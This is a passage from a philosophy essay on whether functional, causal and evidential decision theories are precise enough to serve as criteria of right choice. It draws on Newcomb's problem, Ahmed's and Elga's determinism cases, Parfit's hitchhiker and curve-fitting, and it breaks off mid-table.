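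Someone who cares more about the verdict in the smoking lesion case can choose updateless CDT, whose causal suppositions are as clear as those of ordinary CDT, but must then accept defecting against an exact twin. That is a large concession for a supporter of FDT, because twins who compute the same function are the theory's simplest example of subjunctive dependence. UDT recommends both smoking and cooperating with the twin in a single-player tree, but only if someone has already put the twins' choices in the same information set and treated the lesion as a chance event. Pragmatic FDT also gives both verdicts, but a person must judge which matches count.

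Supporters could reply that someone may still find a better definition. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, which defends FDT's verdicts against Bentham's Bulldog, leaves the definition to people who know more about the research. Demski is willing to treat cases like MacAskill's nationality example as extra requirements for a definition. This is a sensible way to design a theory, but if its designers chose the definition because it recommends one-boxing, that recommendation would be no further evidence that one-boxing is right.

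## Whether the causal and evidential theories are themselves precise

FDT's supporters can also answer the demand for a definition by asking whether rival theories are any more precise. CDT needs facts about what would happen if one acted differently, and EDT needs probabilities given acts that the agent may never perform. If philosophers cannot define these clearly either, imprecision is no reason to reject FDT in particular.

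### What would have happened otherwise

Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT weights each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual, such as "if she took both boxes, she would get $1,000". Its advice therefore depends on which counterfactuals are true, and the same words can express different counterfactuals. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* describes two people on top of a high building with no safety net below. One tells the other that she would die if she jumped. The other replies that she has no death wish, so there would be a net if she jumped. Both seem right, because the first speaker holds fixed the missing net and the second holds fixed her own wish to live.

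Newcomb's problem allows the same two readings. Someone who has taken both boxes might say that if she had taken one, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich. She might also say that the prediction would have been the same and she would have got nothing. Dorst argues in *counterfactuals and causal decision theory* that on one plausible reading, Gibbard and Harper's theory agrees with EDT. Causal theorists avoid this by stipulating that they hold fixed everything the act doesn't influence.

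Lewis tried to say more exactly what stays the same. He judged counterfactuals by the possible worlds most similar to ours, but granted that similarity is vague and that context helps settle which resemblances matter. For an ordinary act, the most similar worlds are supposed to match ours until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as a neuron firing against our laws of nature, and the agent acts differently.

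Lewis's standard doesn't specify how long "shortly before" is. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, a dam bursts and sweeps several cars off a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. We must be imagining that the drivers took another route some minutes earlier, since we don't suppose that the cars would have vanished. This vagueness rarely affects a decision, because few people have anything at stake in the last moments before their own choices.

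### Betting on the Past

Ahmed has a case in which much more depends on what stays the same. He sets it out in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie believes that the world is deterministic, meaning that the laws of nature and the state of the world at any one time together settle everything that happens. She also believes that she is free to raise or lower her hand. Let P be the claim that the laws and the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, determine that she will now lower it. The date is so remote that it can't count as "shortly before" her choice. Each movement of her hand places a bet:

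| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower her hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Let p be Suzie's probability for P. If she holds the past fixed, as Lewis does, raising her hand is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and lowering it is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Raising it is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends raising it. But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, P is false and she will lose $1, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she will win $1. EDT therefore recommends lowering it, and everyone Ahmed asked, in seminars and in pubs, recommended the same.

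The philosopher Cian Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On his view, if Suzie raised her hand, the world would always have been in a state that led to her raising it, and P would be false. Raising her hand is then worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1, so CDT recommends lowering it. CDT's recommendation has changed even though the formula, the payoffs and Suzie's beliefs about the actual world are the same as before.

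As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, the remote past and the laws of nature are each outside an agent's control, but together they entail what she does. She therefore can't hold both fixed while considering a different act.

A causal theorist also can't simply adopt Dorr's standard. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz discusses Dorr's example of Frank, who has devoted his life to defending a true deterministic theory of physics. Frank would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure he won't. By Lewis's standard, if he did give the money, there would have been a small miracle, his theory would be false and he would have wasted his life, so CDT advises him to keep it. Dorr's standard avoids this result, but it would make the donation look just as disastrous if Frank had instead devoted his life to a very detailed hypothesis about the remote past.

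Someone might reply that the trouble comes from combining determinism with freedom. Pruss (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, argues that if determinism holds, one of the two values an agent tries to compare is undefined, so someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate. Joyce similarly doubts that Ahmed's bet is the kind of choice to which a causal dominance argument applies. This reply would leave CDT with no advice for the many people who believe in determinism.

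Ahmed also has a version for laws that involve chance. Suppose the laws make a claim Q about the remote past 20% likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising it wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. With the past fixed, raising her hand is better by $2 whether or not Q is true. But by the probabilities the laws give, raising it has an expected value of 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20, and lowering it has an expected value of $0.20.

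A different theory of causation would also reverse CDT's advice. Some philosophers think that a cause is anything a free agent could use to manipulate something else. Ahmed points out that on this view Suzie's act affects the remote past, so CDT recommends that she lower her hand. He finds it incredible that everything we do would affect the distant past, but he doesn't claim to have refuted the view.

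### Elga's dilemma

One might hope that a better account of counterfactuals would remove the problem. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that none can, so long as the theory always supposes acts in the same way. An agent thinks that D, a deterministic theory of physics, is more likely than not. She can raise her hand or keep it down, and Elga considers two problems she might face:

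- **Betting on the laws.** Raising her hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about being right.
- **Newcomb on the past.** She gets a large prize M if H is true and a small bonus T for keeping her hand down. H is the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand.

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in Betting on the laws. In Newcomb on the past, keeping her hand down earns the bonus whether or not H is true, and she cannot affect H, so a two-boxer should want her to keep it down.

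Now let the theory suppose each act in any way it likes. The results are probabilities for the four combinations of H and D:

| Supposed act | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, and D without H entails that she doesn't.

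1. In Betting on the laws, raising her hand is worth a and keeping it down is worth d + f. The first must be larger, so a is greater than d.
2. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T.
3. The second must be larger however big M is and however small T is. This is possible only if a + b is no greater than d, so a is no greater than d.
4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other.

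The proof applies to EDT, which gives up the two-boxing verdict, and to the causal theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce. Wedgwood's benchmark theory can give both verdicts because it does more than average the values of outcomes on the supposition of an act.

Elga, himself a causal theorist, lists several possible solutions without endorsing any. One is to hold the laws fixed in Betting on the laws and the past fixed in Newcomb on the past. But then the theory needs a rule for which to hold fixed, and Elga sees no obvious one for choices that combine the two problems. Another is to use counterfactuals about impossible worlds, which would give CDT the same kind of supposition that critics object to in FDT.

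Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. Suzie would assume that P is false when she considers raising her hand and that P is true when she considers lowering it, so she would lower her hand. The rule is exact enough, but it is new, so causal theorists who adopt it have amended their theory.

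### Fusco's and Gallow's answers

Elga's proof uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco (2023) replies in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates, because leaning towards an act is evidence about what the laws imply she will do. The prizes differ between the two problems, so she may lean towards different acts.

Fusco illustrates this with an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, who could take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the agent would go. The agent starts out 75% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so in Skyrms's model of deliberation she becomes surer of staying, and stays. In another problem, a predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she predicted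 that the agent would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. Going is worth $5 more whatever was predicted, so the agent goes. Although she starts with the same beliefs in both problems, she has different beliefs by the time she acts.

Causal theorists also disagree about this example, even though the choice is easy to describe. Fusco would permit the agent to take the bus for the $15, since by the time she arrived she would be confident that she had done the right thing, whereas on Skyrms's model she stays in Hoboken.

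Fusco is right that the probabilities in Elga's two problems need not end up the same. But Elga has a second proof that concerns only one set of probabilities at a time. Suppose the agent holds both D and H fixed, so that supposing either act leaves their probabilities unchanged. Then a and e both equal the probability of D, and d equals a + b. The second row of the table therefore adds up to at least twice the probability of D, which is more than 1. This is impossible at any stage of deliberation, so a causal theorist still has to let D or H vary. In New Jersey, where nobody is betting on the laws, Fusco's approach can stay neutral about which one varies.

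A pair of bets from Gallow shows why that neutrality can't be maintained. An agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet A pays $10 if there are no violations and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if there are none and $11 otherwise. She should obviously take A. But suppose that acting differently would have required a violation. If she takes A, she gets $10 and would have got $11 from B. If she takes B, she gets $1 and would have got nothing from A. B looks better by $1 whichever bet she expects to take, so CDT won't recommend A however long she deliberates. A matching pair of bets on the initial conditions of the universe raises the same problem for anyone who lets the past vary.

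Gallow's own solution is to keep both of these claims:

- If she had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws.
- If she had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same.

Normally we could combine the two claims and conclude that, if she had chosen differently, both the laws and the initial conditions would have been the same. But together these determine her actual choice, so she would not have chosen differently. Gallow rejects the principle that lets us combine the claims, and CDT then recommends A in both pairs.

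Gallow evaluates each counterfactual with a small causal model, which may include the agent's choice and the laws, or her choice and the initial conditions. No model can include all three, because two of them settle the third. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz points out that some bets therefore get no verdict. Suppose the agent should accept a bet that the laws hold and another that the initial conditions were C. Someone then offers her a single bet that pays exactly what those two would pay together. Gallow's theory has no model for this bet and so gives no recommendation, even though accepting it amounts to accepting the other two.

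Schwarz also shows that choosing different variables can change the answer. If a model represents only the general form of the laws, leaving out the value of one constant, it can also include the initial conditions. It may then imply that some past event would never have happened if the agent had bet against it. Gallow allows that there may be a limit on how unnatural a variable can be, which the theory would also have to specify.

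### Causes or counterfactuals

Philosophers also dispute whether CDT is about causes at all. Brian Hedden, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), argues that evaluating an act by what would happen if one performed it is different from, and better than, evaluating it by what it would cause. In one of his examples, an agent wants a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window.

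Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to her and the effort of throwing is worth −1. If she counts only what her act causes, throwing is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 0. If she counts what would happen after each act, throwing is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 10, since the window will break anyway. Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Inuitive Causal Decision Theory*, finds the same disagreement when two stones would hit a bottle at once and throwing takes no effort. EDT and the counterfactual version of CDT rank throwing and not throwing equally, while a theory that uses the plain word "causes" recommends throwing.

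Gallow replies that none of CDT's founders held the theory Hedden rejects. They occasionally wrote loosely about an act's effects, but they meant that an agent should consider what she can influence, and she can't influence whether this window breaks. All of them endorsed or accepted a version of the theory stated in counterfactuals. Gallow has the stronger argument, but the dispute makes little practical difference because Hedden and the founders would all tell her not to throw.

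In making his case, though, Gallow shows how much the founders left open. Lewis and Skyrms avoided building one analysis of causal influence into CDT so that people with different analyses could share it. They also disagreed with others about how much there is to know about what unperformed acts would have led to. Suppose someone charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if I bet, I would lose $99" and "if I bet, I would lose $100" are both false. The simplest formula gives each a weight of 0, so taking the bet looks no worse than declining it.

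Lewis avoids this by using the chances that the coin would have. Joyce doubts that even the chances are always definite. Suppose you had one more child than you ever actually do. Joyce thinks there is no definite chance that she would become a dentist, and he allows probabilities in such cases to fall anywhere within certain limits. Deciding whether to have a child is an ordinary choice, so this indeterminacy arises outside strange bets too, but it seldom decides what anyone should do.

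### What an evidential agent should expect

EDT doesn't need counterfactuals, and it gives Suzie a definite answer whichever counterfactuals are true. Its difficulties are with conditional probabilities. P(S | A) is undefined when P(A) is zero, because calculating it means dividing by P(A). If someone is certain that she will take one box, the evidential value of taking both is therefore undefined for her, and she cannot use EDT to conclude that either option is better.

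Fusco notes that other definitions of conditional probability cover this case. They treat some conditional probabilities as basic, so the agent's other beliefs may not determine them. Lewis's version of CDT can have the same gap, because he defines the utility of A & K as an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A & K. The gap closes only if A and K together settle everything the agent cares about. Even if no sensible person is ever quite certain what she will do, the cosmic-ray case showed that the value of a very unlikely act can depend on what she thinks would explain it.

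A more common complaint is that EDT doesn't specify which evidence to use. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, imagines a version of the smoking lesion in which a gene replaces the lesion and a study of 1,000 people shows the correlation between smoking and cancer. A "naive" evidential theorist applies the study's figures to herself and doesn't smoke. A "sophisticated" one conditions on something that removes the correlation, such as the gene, her craving or her decision to smoke, and then smokes.

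Philosophers disagree about whether EDT recommends smoking or refraining. Yudkowsky and Soares take it to recommend refraining, while Eells's tickle defence was meant to show that it recommends smoking.

Vassend thinks that sophisticated evidential theorists are copying CDT, because they choose what to condition on by asking what would confound the correlation. He argues that if they may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the theories no longer differ. Ahmed gives a rule of thumb that doesn't mention causes. Suppose an oracle reveals that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all those on clay. Anyone betting on a clay match should ignore the 95%, because clay matches are the narrower and more relevant class. A smoker should likewise compare herself with people who share her craving, though she may not find a study of people who resemble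 her in every relevant way.

None of this makes EDT's formula imprecise. The formula uses the agent's own degrees of belief, given everything she knows, rather than the frequencies in a study. If she knows that she has the craving, her probabilities already take it into account. The usual story about the lesion leaves out whether lighting a cigarette would still be bad news to her, and people who disagree about EDT's verdict are filling in that detail differently. Once we specify it, EDT gives one answer. Neither EDT nor CDT has a rule for what she should believe on the basis of a study, and a causal theorist reading the same figures must also decide whether smoking is harmful.

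### How the gaps compare

CDT and FDT can both take a graph as an input. Researchers can check a causal graph against data, but they have no accepted test of this kind for logical dependence. Vassend uses the framework of Pearl and of Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, in which different causal graphs imply different patterns in the data. For example, if a gene explains the whole connection between smoking and cancer, the correlation should vanish among people with the same gene, and also when experimenters decide at random who smokes.

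These methods would not help Suzie. No data could show whether the laws or the remote past would have been different if she had moved her hand the other way, so causal theorists are as short of evidence here as FDT's supporters. But causal theorists, unlike FDT's supporters, have finished answers to choose between. Lewis's standard and Dorr's each give Suzie a verdict, and one can test them against further cases, as Schwarz does with Frank.

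In his reply to MacAskill, Demski points out that the probabilities in a decision problem are already subjective, so an agent's views about what would follow from a different output could be subjective too. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse. His suggestion would make FDT about as precise as EDT, but FDT would no longer guarantee its usual verdicts. An agent who believed that the predictor's forecast would stay the same if her function returned "both boxes" would be right, under FDT, to take both. The laws of probability at least require her ordinary beliefs to be coherent, but there are no agreed rules for beliefs about what a function would have implied if it had returned something it cannot return.

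The theories therefore differ greatly in precision, but only in degree. EDT is the most precise of the three, because it needs only beliefs that the agent normally has. CDT also needs a standard for counterfactuals, and the proposed standards disagree mainly when someone has a stake in the exact laws of nature or the exact state of the remote past. They agree in everyday choices, such as a student's decision whether to study, partly because the changes to the past that Dorr has in mind would normally be microscopic.

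FDT's advice to the student is equally clear, since nothing else depends on her decision function. Its advice has gaps when a predictor is merely similar to the agent, when two people think alike, or when today's decision about the gym resembles next week's. Some of these situations are common, and they include most versions of Newcomb's problem, which FDT's supporters most want to get right.

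## How much precision a criterion of right choice needs

How serious these gaps are depends on what we want a theory of choice for. A criterion of rightness states what makes a choice right, whether or not anyone could apply it while deciding. A decision procedure is a method that someone uses to choose. Utilitarians have relied on this distinction for decades to answer the complaint that nobody could put their theory into practice.

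### A standard nobody can calculate

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would do more good. Suppose someone sees a stranger drowning. If she stops to compare the consequences of helping and not helping, the stranger drowns, and she has in effect chosen not to help. Critics also argue that a utilitarian could never finish deliberating. If she calculates whether A or B is better, calculating is itself an option, C, which she has to compare with A and B. Making that comparison is another option, D, and so on without end.

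Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, and again in a Polish version of the paper (1973), replies that these arguments count only against the method of estimating and comparing consequences. A utilitarian can accept the criterion without using that method. She may follow rules of thumb, toss a coin or consult a horoscope, and use the criterion to judge how well each of these works. Bales compares the criterion to Newton's laws. Someone in a burning building who stopped to calculate from them whether he would survive a jump from the window would die in the fire, but that is no objection to the laws.

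MacAskill makes the same point about chess. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but someone who kept only that in mind would play badly. Players do better with rules such as "don't get your Queen out too early". Nobody thinks we should change the definition of winning just because it is hard to work out which moves lead to a win. MacAskill adds that he is very glad he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, because considering every possible act and state of the world would take years.

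Tractability is therefore a demand on procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no realistic agent could solve the equations for any of the three theories. This is a good reason not to use the theories for everyday choices, but it is no evidence that any of them is false. A criterion can be correct even if it is impossible to compute. One example is the rule of betting that a computer program will eventually stop if and only if it will. Greene (2018) observes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that an act has the same results however the agent selected it. The best act for someone who has little time and is bad at arithmetic is therefore the same as it would be for a perfect calculator in her place.

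The distinction is a little harder to apply to decision theory than to ethics. Bales was defending a theory on which rightness depends on an act's actual consequences, which people often cannot know. EDT, CDT and FDT define the right choice using the agent's own probabilities and utilities. One reason for doing so might be to give her a standard she can use. Another is that we don't want to call a sensible bet wrong because it happened to lose, and that reason doesn't require her to be able to finish the calculation. If she runs out of time, we may excuse her, but the answer she didn't reach can still be the right one.

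### Testing, guiding and programming

Imprecision in a criterion differs from intractability because unlimited time to calculate would not fix it. How much the imprecision matters depends on what someone uses the criterion for.

One use of a criterion of right choice is to explain verdicts about cases and be tested against them. Bales mentions the criterion that an act is right if and only if it has the property of being right. No case could refute it, but it explains nothing. Bales also recalls Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether the things are pious because the gods love them. He and Euthyphro agree on the first, so being loved by the gods cannot be what makes something pious. A criterion of right choice has to name a feature that makes choices right. We must also be able to tell whether a choice has that feature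 without first deciding whether the choice is right, because otherwise the criterion will agree with whatever we already think.

Someone who wants guidance from a decision theory can ignore gaps in cases she will never face, but she needs answers for the situations she meets. Causal theorists' disagreement about what would have been true in 10 million BC makes no difference to a student deciding whether to study. A theory that was perfectly clear about infallible predictors but unclear about friends who half understand each other would be easy to test but wouldn't give her much help.

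A program has to do something with every input, so a programmer has to fill every gap before running it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT yields "a concrete step-by-step procedure", but only given a probabilistic model of the world and a theory of what depends on the agent's function. For Newcomb's problem, a programmer could draw the graph of these dependencies by hand, and the program would then take one box. In an unfamiliar problem, the program would have to draw the graph itself. It would also have to finish in a reasonable time, so tractability matters here too. MacAskill expects that the best procedure to code into an AI will be far messier than EDT, CDT or FDT, and will depend on particular facts about the world and on the system's computing power.

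None of these uses requires perfect precision. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but we can still advise bald men to wear hats in the sun. The advice is unclear only for men whose hair is thinning, and it matters less whether they follow it. The phrase "shortly before" in Lewis's account of counterfactuals is vague in the same harmless way. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an educated person looks for only as much exactness as the subject allows, and that ethics allows less than mathematics.

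Suppose, though, that a definition of baldness left it open whether a man with no hair at all is bald. Aristotle's remark would not excuse it, because there is nothing inexact about that case. In a borderline case we are unsure of the verdict, so a theory loses little by giving none. But a theory's central examples are the ones its supporters are most confident about, and they are also the evidence for the theory. If the theory gives no verdict on those examples, they don't support it.

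### A theory left general on purpose

FDT's supporters cannot treat Newcomb's problem as a borderline case, because they think the right answer is clear and offer it as a reason to accept the theory. Yet FDT's recommendation is uncertain when the predictor does not simulate the agent.

MacAskill's description of FDT as a "promissory note" is most damaging when we try to test the theory. Suppose a predictor forecasts people's choices from their handwriting. A supporter who thinks the agent should take one box can say that the forecast depends on her decision function, while another who thinks she should take both can say that the forecast is merely correlated with it. If they decide this way, FDT will never give an answer they dislike, but only because they checked the answer before deciding whether the forecast depends on her function. This raises Socrates's question again, whether one-boxing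 is right because the forecast depends on her function or we call it dependence because we think one-boxing is right.

FDT can still be tested on other cases. Its supporters and most of its critics agree that it recommends cooperating with an exact twin and refusing to pay in mechanical blackmail, even after the letter has arrived. People can count those verdicts for or against the theory without first having a definition.

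Demski replies that FDT's vagueness was "partly by design", because the term was meant to cover a group of related theories and show what they have in common "without making too many commitments". MacAskill finds it striking that the FDT paper never mentions Demski's standard of success, expected utility according to the agent's prior. Demski answers that Yudkowsky and Soares chose to write about the hardest examples, where uncertainty about logic makes that standard unclear.

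Leaving a theory general can be reasonable, as it was when Lewis and Skyrms left the analysis of causal influence open. Causal theorists fill in the details differently, but nearly all still recommend taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The attempts to define FDT's notion of dependence, by contrast, give the same results for simulations but different results for twins, genes and lesions. Demski can reasonably use "FDT" as an umbrella term for a research programme, but Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a single rule that outperforms CDT and EDT. To support that claim, they need one version that gives all the verdicts they list.

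MacAskill's separate objection would remain even if the definition were finished. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that FDT is the best procedure to follow, and then treat this as showing which acts are right. For example, they write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope she didn't follow it. If a long-dead predictor had filled her boxes and her parents could see inside them, they would hope she followed CDT and took both.

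FDT can still be stated as a criterion. Its formula ranks the possible outputs of the agent's function in a given situation, and one can define the right act as the one the best output prescribes. Rule utilitarians do something similar when they call an act right because it follows a rule whose general acceptance would do the most good. MacAskill's objection shows that evidence about the success of people who follow FDT doesn't by itself support FDT's definition of the right act. A supporter also has to explain why an act should count as right because it comes from a successful rule, when another act available at that moment would cause a better result.

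### Fair problems

The evidence that FDT succeeds is also incomplete. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory does best in every possible setting, since a mind reader could always pay $1,000,000 to people who follow some other theory. They limit their claim to problems they call fair, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only whether the agent will take one box, not why. They have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

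Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define fairness exactly. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while followers of other theories may win. The game fits the informal definition of fairness because only behaviour affects the outcome, but it seems rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her score with Carl's, who follows causal decision theory, in a corresponding game where the aim is to act differently from Carl. They don't know how to construct such corresponding games in general.

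The informal definition of fairness also seems to exclude one of their own examples. In the smoking lesion case, whether the agent gets cancer depends mainly on the lesion, which is neither part of the agent's behaviour nor a result of it. Taken literally, the definition makes the case unfair, so FDT's success there is no evidence that it is better than EDT.

Greene has a more careful definition, on which a problem is "theory-extensional" if its conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu drug, we would not conclude that the drug was worse than a placebo. Likewise, a demon who kills causal theorists is no evidence against CDT. Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional, and so is the smoking lesion, since the lesion harms people whatever theory they follow. Fiona's game is harder to classify.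 The rule "don't do what FDT recommends" refers to a theory, but "don't do what my neighbour would do" mentions none and punishes the same people if the neighbour happens to follow FDT. Whether the game is fair depends on what "essential" means.

Even an exact definition of fairness would not determine which theory does better, because the two sides measure success differently. Greene compares a decision problem to an experiment and asks what the experimenter should vary. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. If she varies the theory that people follow, and lets an accurate predictor examine them first, those with a one-boxing theory tend to get $1,000,000 and those with a two-boxing theory $1,000. MacAskill argues that it begs the question to say FDT does better in the standard cases, since causal theorists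 think that two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Greene favours varying the theory and thinks that rationality should not hinder those who have it, but this preference needs an argument that doesn't rest on the results of the experiment.

Greene's approach doesn't support everything Yudkowsky and Soares want to say, either. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, nothing the agent does, including adopting a theory, can have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produces agents, not how well the agents decide. FDT recommends one-boxing no matter when the forecast was made, provided that the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal "or even (on a formal level) what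 optimality consists in".

### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT without its undefined parts. In global expected utility theory, the right act is the one with the highest expected utility, and the same holds for rules, dispositions, characters and anything else we evaluate. Utilitarians have long done something similar. Adams notes in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976) that Jeremy Bentham judged motives directly by their effects. MacAskill proposes to calculate these expected utilities causally, and calls the result global CDT.

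In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver who is very good at predicting people finds a traveller dying in the desert. He will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and once they are there he cannot make her pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of CDT and EDT would not pay, so the driver leaves them behind, while followers of FDT pay and live. According to global CDT, paying is the wrong act, because she is already safe and paying costs her $1,000, but being someone who pays is the right disposition, because it causes the driver to rescue her. On MacAskill's view, the act is irrational but comes from a disposition that it is rational to have, so no one thing is both rational and irrational.

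This theory is no less precise than CDT, and it explains why people admire those who keep their word to strangers. But it implies that if the traveller has the right disposition, she will pay and will be acting wrongly. Someone attracted to FDT because paying seems like the right act will not be satisfied with an account of why it is good to be disposed to pay.

Global CDT's recommendations also differ from FDT's whenever a disposition has no useful effects. If a predictor examined the agent last week, no disposition she adopts today will fill the box. If she is about to play a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin in another room, neither her disposition nor her act influences the twin, so global CDT recommends both defecting and being disposed to defect. MacAskill's claim that cooperators are the right sort of people to be relies on repeated games, or on other people being able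 to see what the agent is like.

### Commitment in place of a theory of choice

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, also separates the act from the policy behind it, but wants to keep FDT's advice. The essay starts with another blackmailer who predicts people well and threatens only those he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that the victim should commit in advance to not paying, if she can. Schmied generalises this into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand.

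Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver in Parfit's case and refuses the blackmailer. She need not believe that her act changes the past, or that it is rational in the ordinary sense. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how exactly "we should force our future selves to be irrational". Schmied thinks people can bind themselves like this, much as someone can get up early because she told herself to the night before.

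On this reading, MacAskill was right that FDT is not a rival to CDT, and FDT's supporters can agree with him without giving up their practical advice. One reader suggested that the best decision algorithm need not output the rational act, a point familiar from the dispute between act and rule utilitarians. Schmied replied that FDT's supporters make the much stranger claim that the act that looks irrational at the time is correct. Schmied thinks they are right, and offers commitment theory mainly as an easier place for sceptics to start. A note to the essay says that it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics, and the series *Decision theory and metaphysics* then defends the metaphysics that Schmied thinks FDT requires.

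Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected to giving up the word "rational" so early. He would rather look for a more elegant account on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that theorists already separate the choice between EDT and CDT from the choice between updating and not updating, so rationality may have two sides. Dai's preference for one rule is a preference for simplicity, which is a reason to keep looking for such a rule but doesn't show that one exists.

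Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically good", since it covers only what it would be good to have committed to. But this protects it from counterexamples in the same way that the rule "right acts are the acts that are right" is protected. Applying it requires working out which commitments are good, and Schmied leaves those details for later. One reader asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 in every $10 ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split the money and both get nothing if the other refuses. That commitment would work well against people who give in but terribly against people who have committed to refusing.

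The proposal also does not define the relation that FDT relies on. Schmied acknowledges that we still need the right counterfactuals to know what to commit to when facing someone similar but not identical. An agent who judges commitments by their causal effects will defect against her twin, so commitment theory matches FDT's recommendations only when combined with a suitable theory of counterfactuals.

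The criterion must also specify when the agent is supposed to have made the commitment. A promise she makes to herself today can influence only later predictions. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has yet been predicted in enough detail for this to matter. That is a good answer for someone who wants guidance, but philosophers test theories on cases in which the prediction has already been made. In Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which Schmied regards as the academic theory closest to FDT, the right choice is the one the agent would have bound herself to make given her initial probabilities, before she had any evidence.

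Greene calculates this causally for Newcomb's problem. A person without evidence doesn't know whether the prediction is still to come. Let p be her probability that it is, and suppose that the predictor is almost perfect. Compared with binding herself to two-boxing, binding herself to one-boxing gains her $1,000,000 if the prediction is still to come, and costs her the $1,000 in the transparent box either way. The expected gain is therefore $1,000,000p − $1,000, which is positive only if p is above 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone could say what p should be for a person with no evidence. FDT avoids this difficulty because the output of a function has no date, but to use that answer its supporters need the account of dependence that they have not yet given.

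## Weighing a simple rule against an unacceptable verdict

Even if FDT's supporters supplied that account, and the finished theory were as short as they hope, it would still recommend some acts that most people find absurd, as the short versions of EDT and CDT do in XOR blackmail and in Damascus. A supporter of any of these theories could reply that a simple theory deserves some trust even when it conflicts with a strong verdict. Scientists trust simple theories in this way and can explain why.

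### Why a closer fit can be worse

A researcher measures y at five values of x:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The true law is y = x, and the reading at x = 2 is too high by 1, but she knows neither of these things. One curve passes through all five points exactly:

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4

The straight line closest to the readings is y = x + 0.2, which misses every one of them. But at x = 6, where the true value is 6, the line predicts 6.2 and the curve predicts 51. The curve does badly because it has to bend sharply to reach the one bad reading, a mistake scientists call overfitting.

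Statisticians can estimate how much misfit to accept. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, introduced philosophers to a method that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. It estimates how well each kind of curve will predict new readings. Extra adjustable numbers let a curve fit the old readings more closely, partly by fitting their errors, so Akaike subtracts a penalty for each one. If the errors follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, the score is, apart from a constant,

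score = −(sum of squared misses) / 2σ² − k

Here k is how many adjustable numbers the curve has, and a higher score is better.

| Curve | k | Sum of squared misses | Score if σ = 0.5 | Score if σ = 0.1 |
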